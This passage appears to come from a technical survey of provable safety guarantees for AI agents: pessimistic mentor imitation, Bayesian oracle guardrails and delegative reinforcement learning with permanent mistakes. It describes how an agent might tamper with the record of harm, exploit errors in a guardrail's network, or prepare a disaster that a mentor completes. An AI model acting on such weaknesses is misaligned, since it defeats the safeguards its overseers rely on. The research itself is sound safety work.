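An example from Cohen and Hutter shows why inherited situations matter. A mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. Whatever the value of β, the pessimistic agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Let E be the event that an observer becomes 99% sure that the choices favour heads. E would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain to happen eventually if the agent makes most of them.

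Yet if β is high enough, the precedent theorem implies that the agent is very unlikely to trigger E itself. Both results can hold only if the agent brings the record close to the threshold and the mentor, choosing normally, supplies the last heads. This is harmless in the example, but a guarantee about who acts last would be of little use if an optimiser could prepare a disaster that a mentor then completes by accident.

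The protection is stronger for actions that the mentor would not take in any situation. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent never takes such an action approaches 1 as β approaches 1. The result requires that a program can check quickly enough whether the mentor's probability for an action is zero.

### How early an agent can recognise an event

The definition of an event causes a related problem. Each history in E ends with an action, before the result of that action appears. Suppose the agent takes an action that sets off an explosion. The event "the record shows an explosion" first happens at the next step, when every available action triggers it. Both the pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs therefore hand control to a mentor, who is formally the first to cause the event. The theorem holds even though the agent has already set off the explosion.

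Either agent would have some reason to avoid an explosion it could foresee, since it would expect punishment to follow. But this depends on correct predictions, which neither theorem guarantees early in the agent's life. The full protection applies only if a program can recognise the event from the history and the proposed action alone. "This action will probably cause an explosion" is such an event.

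Cohen makes the same distinction between causing an event E immediately and causing it eventually. Taking an action that will eventually cause E with at least a stated probability is an event that happens immediately, so the theorem applies to it, but recognising it may take much more computation than recognising E. Cohen's example of an event worth avoiding is "Everyone is probably about to be dead."

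A program that recognises such events needs a world model good enough to forecast them. If that model adds 100 bits to the 30-bit description, L has to rise from 2³¹ to 2¹³¹, or about 2.7 × 10³⁹. The cap on the number of safety interventions then rises to about 2 × 10⁴³, and for the pessimistic agent, 1 − β has to shrink by a factor of about 10³⁰.

Some harms may have no short description. For instance, a long series of ordinary decisions might gradually ruin an institution, with no simple test to identify the decision that went too far. The designers don't have to write the description, but they have to set β or L high enough to allow for its length. They would have to guess that length, and if they guessed too low, the guarantee would not cover the harm.

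Some protection remains against harms that a mentor has already caused, because a second occurrence is still an unprecedented event, which takes a few more bits to describe. If L is 1,000 times the minimum needed for E, then under the formula for repeated events the optimiser avoids causing E until mentors have done so about 36 times. The same harm on a larger scale can also count as unprecedented, such as sending a thousand misleading emails in an hour when a mentor has sent only one. But neither agent has much protection against harms that its mentors cause routinely.

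### A cautious estimate of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a separate system, the oracle, for forecasting. They assume that people have specified what counts as harm, possibly in ordinary language. An agent proposes an action, the oracle calculates an upper bound on the probability of harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if the bound is too high.

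The oracle's hypotheses are like a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory. The guardrail uses the highest estimate of harm from any member whose theory is still plausible, just as the imitator uses the lowest probability assigned by any model in its top set.

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit guarantee for data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. They select the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. After some number of observations, which the theorem does not specify, the selected hypothesis's estimate of the probability of harm is never below the true probability.

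For data that can depend on everything that came before, they prove a whole-lifetime guarantee. The oracle keeps a top set of hypotheses, chosen by the same rule as in the imitation algorithm. If α is less than δ · w, then

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate in the top set, at any step or for any proposed action.

Ville's inequality again keeps the truth in the set of hypotheses. The guarantee for the more difficult kind of data uses the worst estimate in that set, so it holds from the first step. The result for independent data holds only once the truth has more weight than any other hypothesis.

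Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler bound for dependent data, which divides the largest product of a hypothesis's weight and its predicted probability of harm by δ · w. This bound is valid from the start but often too loose to be useful. Suppose the true hypothesis is 20 bits long, so that w = 2⁻²⁰, and δ = 0.01. If a hypothesis with half the weight predicts harm with a probability of one in a million, the bound is at least 52, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

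They also show that the inequality about the truth's weight can't be much improved for dependent data. In their example, the truth gives a particular first observation probability δ, a rival predicts it with certainty, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If that observation occurs, which has probability δ under the truth, it multiplies the odds of the truth against its rival by δ, and no later evidence can restore them.

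Both harm bounds apply to one action at a time, so the total risk depends heavily on the guardrail's threshold. If the guardrail allows 25 actions that each carry an independent 10% risk of harm, the chance of at least one harm is 93%.

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The machine explodes if a single reward is too high, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. There are 1,024 equally likely rules for how the arms pay, and each episode lasts at most 25 pulls. They ran 10,000 episodes per setting. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare and rewards were low. With α near 1, it seldom blocked anything, and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the hypotheses, sometimes better and sometimes worse. For a 1% failure probability,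 the theorem requires α to be below about 0.00001, which is in the range where the guardrail blocked almost every action.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems. A simple hypothesis can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a harmless action that nobody has tried. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate such actions.

They also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. As in the stored-reward problem, a hypothesis about real harm and one about recorded harm make the same predictions until somebody tampers, and successful tampering would favour the hypothesis about recorded harm. With a small enough α, the top set probably contains both hypotheses until then. If the hypothesis about real harm counts tampering itself as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

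In practice, a neural network would have to estimate these probabilities, and the agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit the network's mistakes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a similar guardrail for a system that makes predictions, with a margin for estimation error. The guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by at least a set amount, compared with giving no predictions. People decide how large an increase is acceptable over the whole deployment. The paper's theorems bound the probability that training produces a predictor that exceeds this limit despite the guardrail.

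## Regret bounds where mistakes can be permanent

Ebtekar and Cohen's regret bound covers every computable environment, but if the true environment takes 100 bits to describe, the bound gives no information about performance for roughly the first 10⁶³ steps. Other researchers have proved bounds with much better rates by assuming more about the world. Most of them assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, so their bounds don't apply where a catastrophe is possible. Two lines of work drop that assumption and let the agent ask a mentor for help.

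### Why ordinary regret bounds exclude traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions and two possible environments. In the first environment, action *a* gives a reward of 1 at every step, but taking action *b* once puts the agent in a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to guess. If it chooses *a* first with probability q, its expected regret over T steps is about (1 − q)T in the first environment and qT in the second. In at least one of them, its expected regret is therefore at least about T/2, so its average regret per step stays at or above about 1/2 however long it runs.

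Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming there are no traps, or by returning the agent to its starting state after each episode. Others measure performance only from the agent's current position, as asymptotic optimality does. Kosoy considers these approaches unacceptable for controlling a spacecraft or performing surgery, unless a simulation captures everything that matters.

### Delegative Reinforcement Learning

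Kosoy's agent can either act or query the mentor, who then acts in its place. (Kosoy calls the mentor an advisor and a query a delegation.) The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and the agent always observes the current state.
- The agent starts with N equally weighted hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes both the environment and the mentor's policy.
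- Under every hypothesis, the mentor never takes an action that loses long-term value, and in each state takes one of the best long-term actions with a probability above ε.

The agent divides time into blocks. At the start of each block, it samples a hypothesis according to the current weights and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor has some chance of taking that action under every surviving hypothesis. If so, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it queries the mentor. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule and permanently drops any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η.

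While the true hypothesis survives, every action that passes the check is one the mentor might take, so it can't lead into a trap. The true hypothesis has prior weight 1/N, so by Ville's inequality the probability that its weight ever falls to η is at most ηN. Dropping other hypotheses can only increase that weight. With 10 hypotheses and η = 0.001, the agent therefore has at least a 99% chance of never entering a trap.

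The agent can also do much better than its mentor. If the mentor turns left 90% of the time and right 10%, an imitator also has to turn right only about 10% of the time. Kosoy's agent can turn right every time once all the surviving hypotheses give the mentor some chance of turning right. The mentor only has to show which actions are safe, and the agent works out which of them yield the most reward. If every action is safe, even a mentor who acts at random meets the conditions.

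In the comments on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a reader asked whether the agent takes an action only after seeing the human take it in the same state. Kosoy answered that the agent generalises through its hypotheses. If it needed to see the human act in each state, its regret would grow with the number of states rather than the number of hypotheses.

### The bound as the discount factor approaches 1

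A discount factor of γ gives the agent a planning horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy proves that, for γ close enough to 1,

regret < C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4).

Regret here is a discounted average on a scale from 0 to 1, and A is the number of actions. Roughly speaking, a mistake that isn't fatal can lose the agent τ steps' worth of reward. C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

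With 10 hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1, τ = 10 and C = 1, the bound falls to 1% when the planning horizon reaches about 3 × 10¹⁶ steps. The "limit" in this result is over designs, not over time, because each γ needs its own settings and the resulting bound covers the whole discounted lifetime of the agent with those settings, including its first step.

The number of queries is bounded because every query is informative. When the agent asks about an action, the hypothesis it is following usually gives the mentor more than an ε chance of taking it, while another hypothesis with a weight of at least η gives no chance, so the mentor's choice helps to distinguish them. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so it needs on the order of ln N/(ηε) queries. A smaller η protects the true hypothesis better but requires more queries, and the value of η that best balances the two shrinks like (1 −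 γ)^(1/4). In the example, the probability that the agent ever makes more than 500 million queries is at most about 2%.

### A disaster the mentor can't prevent

The mentor must never lose long-term value, which is a strict requirement. If a disaster could happen at any step until somebody averts it, every delay loses value, so a mentor who doesn't know how to avert it fails just by waiting. Kosoy had such a case in mind, in which an aligned AI might have to stop an unaligned one that people couldn't stop by themselves. A generalised version of the theorem lets the mentor lose value slowly while the danger lasts.

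In one example of this version, someone has to enter a secret code of n binary digits to avert the disaster. At each step, the disaster happens anyway with probability δ. Confirming a wrong code also causes it. The mentor almost never confirms a wrong code, but searches for the right one by pressing keys at random, which takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps. The agent has a fixed number of hypotheses about the code, so it can enter each candidate and let the mentor decide whether to confirm it.

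Let δ be about n⁻⁵ and 1 − γ about n⁻⁶. The probability of disaster is then of order n⁻⁴ for someone who knows the code and at most of order n^(−1/4) for the agent. For the mentor alone, it approaches 1. With a 30-digit code, ignoring constants, the probability is one in 810,000 for someone who knows the code, and the bound for the agent is 43%. The mentor would search for about a billion steps, long enough for 44 disasters on average, and so would almost certainly fail.

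An agent can therefore be much safer than its mentor. But the proven rate is slow, since the agent's bound reaches 1% only when the code has 100 million digits.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Kosoy's agent must compute with an explicit list of hypotheses about the whole environment. Plaut and colleagues instead make assumptions about the mentor's policy and about how risk changes between similar situations. As before, each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at one step. Regret is the product of the mentor's payoffs minus the product of the agent's payoffs. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

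Regret is much harder to keep small when payoffs are multiplied, because the total extra risk has to go to zero, not just the average. Under the usual sum of payoffs, an agent does well if its average regret per step goes to zero, so an extra risk of 1/√T per step is acceptable. Over a million steps, though, that is a 0.1% risk taken a million times, and the chance of survival is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Plaut and colleagues show that this is possible under two conditions. The first, local generalization, limits how much risk the agent takes by copying what the mentor did in a similar situation. Let x be the current situation and x′ another one. In x, the payoff of the mentor's action for x and the payoff of the mentor's action for x′ may differ by at most

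L · (distance between x and x′).

The second condition is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. A finite Littlestone dimension, d, is enough. This is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner if some policy in the class is always right and the learner sees the correct action after each guess.

Some simple classes fail this test, such as the class of policies that act whenever a number exceeds a fixed threshold between 0 and 1. An adversary can force mistakes forever by choosing numbers inside the range where the threshold might still lie. For such classes, Plaut and colleagues use a weaker measure called the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. For thresholds it is 1. A finite VC dimension is enough if the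 inputs are chosen partly at random, so that they can't be concentrated too heavily in any small region.

### What happens without these conditions

Without a learnable class, an agent that rarely asks for help can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, as in the earlier construction with many unrelated sections. This holds even if the agent knows every input in advance, but it depends on the number of sections. With T sections, a wrong action has at most an L/(2T) chance of causing a catastrophe, so even an agent that was always wrong would survive with probability at least about e^(−L/2), which is 61% for L = 1. With fewer sections, each mistake can be more dangerous, and the chance of survival goes to zero as long as the sections still greatly outnumber the queries.

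Without local generalization, a single mistake can be fatal. Plaut and colleagues prove that the problem can then be impossible even when the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are partly random. In Christiano's hard case for imitators, for example, a learner that follows the majority makes at most one mistake, which is about as easy as online learning gets, but learnability is not enough when that mistake is fatal. Local generalization limits the harm from each mistake, provided that the agent acts only in familiar situations.

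### The risk at one horizon

If n numbers describe each input, the 2024 algorithm's total extra risk falls roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)). *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general method, for which the extra risk and the share of steps on which it asks for help both fall roughly like T^(−1/(2n+2)). With n = 1 and T = 1 billion steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the older method has an extra risk of 0.1% and asks for help on 3% of steps, while both figures are about 0.6% for the newer method.

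The 2025 proof lets us calculate the risk without unknown constants when there are two actions and the Littlestone dimension is d. As before, an ordinary learner proposes actions, and the agent asks for help when a situation is further than a set distance from familiar ones. To train the learner, the agent also asks for help at an average of k randomly chosen steps.

The learner needs at most d corrections, but the random queries catch each mistake only with probability k/T. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most d · T/k. Each one adds a risk of at most L times the set distance. With the recommended settings, this gives

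total extra risk ≤ L · d · T^(−1/(2n+2)).

For n = 1, L = 1, d = 10 and T = 1 billion, the agent makes about 5.6 million random queries and at most about 1,800 mistakes, each with a risk of no more than one in 31,600. If the mentor never causes a catastrophe, the agent's chance of causing one is at most 5.6%. The bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, so all 1,800 could come in the first few thousand steps, and any catastrophe among them could end the process.

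The designers need a horizon of 10¹² steps to reduce the bound to 1%. A longer horizon is safer because the agent uses a stricter test of familiarity and asks more questions in total, including about a billion at random in this case. The necessary horizon is 10¹⁸ steps with n = 2 and 10⁶⁶ steps with n = 10.

The agent has to know T in advance. Plaut and colleagues note that a standard doubling trick removes this requirement: the agent runs for T₀ steps, restarts with a horizon of 2T₀, then 4T₀, and so on. For catastrophic risk, the first block matters most. With n = 1, the bounds for all the blocks add up to

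L · d · T₀^(−1/4) · (1 + 0.84 + 0.71 + …) ≈ 6.3 · L · d · T₀^(−1/4).

If T₀ is small, this total is above 1, so it is useless. But with L = 1, d = 10 and T₀ = 1.6 × 10¹⁵, it is 1%. This calculation, which is not in the paper, extends the finite-horizon result to a whole-lifetime guarantee with δ = 0.01. The guarantee requires about 250 billion random queries in the first block.

### From survival to reward

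A useful agent has to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, so the 2025 paper considers Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, where some mistakes are permanent. Plaut and colleagues run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state and compare their total rewards. If the mentor goes to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever and the agent goes to one that gives 0 forever, the agent's regret is T − 1, even though it could do no better once it was in that state.

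They prove that if an algorithm's total extra risk is at most R for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, its regret in reward is at most (T + 1) · R. The same algorithm works unchanged. Since it never observes payoffs, its behaviour must meet the bound for all these functions at once, including ones that measure the chance of ending up in particular states. The agent's states are therefore nearly as good as the mentor's. The agent loses at most R per step from being in worse states, or T · R in total, and at most another R from choosing worse actions. In the billion-step example, it loses at most about 56 million units of reward out of a possible billion.

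When the agent has a mentor, the possibility of permanent mistakes doesn't worsen the known regret rate. Plaut and colleagues point out that their bound has the same exponent as an earlier one by Ortner and Ryabko, for agents that can recover from every mistake in an infinite state space. However, Plaut and colleagues' theorem compares the agent only with its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible performance even with a mediocre mentor.

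They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It needs a large amount of computation and a perfect measure of the distance between situations, and when n is large, the bounds hardly improve as T grows.

### What narrowing the class buys

A universal prior does not meet the conditions of either approach. Kosoy's bound requires a finite number of hypotheses, N, and grows like N^1.5. If designers kept only the million or so 20-bit hypotheses, and the other numbers from the earlier example stayed the same, the bound would fall to 1% only at a planning horizon of about 2 × 10⁴⁷ steps. The theorem also requires γ to be so close to 1 that, under every hypothesis, the best actions for the agent's horizon are also the best in the long term. No γ is close enough for all computable environments, because for any γ, some of them give their rewards beyond that horizon.

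*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a predecessor of Kosoy's theorem, allows infinitely many hypotheses. It shows that a Bayesian agent gets most of the available value in the limit of long-term planning, but the result needs a stronger assumption about the mentor. Computable environments can also have infinitely many states, because what happens next can depend on the entire history, and no history occurs twice.

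The learnability condition fails because computable policies can produce every combination of actions on any finite set of inputs, so the policy class has infinite VC and Littlestone dimensions. Local generalization fails because the universal class includes environments in which an action is safe before step N and fatal at step N, with no other visible change. Requiring local generalization therefore excludes the sudden deviations that make malign hypotheses dangerous.

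Kosoy's finite list can include malign hypotheses, but there are at most N − 1 of them, and the designers know that the prior weight on the truth is 1/N. They can choose η accordingly, whereas the designers of an agent with a universal prior have to guess w. But neither theorem gives any guarantee if the truth is outside the narrower class.

It can be difficult to tell whether the truth is inside it. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, they suggest that a better description of the images would treat the two spots as dissimilar. The agent needs only the distances between images, not the description. But if images that are close together reliably carry similar risks, the distances already contain much of the knowledge about danger that the agent was supposed to get from its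 mentor.
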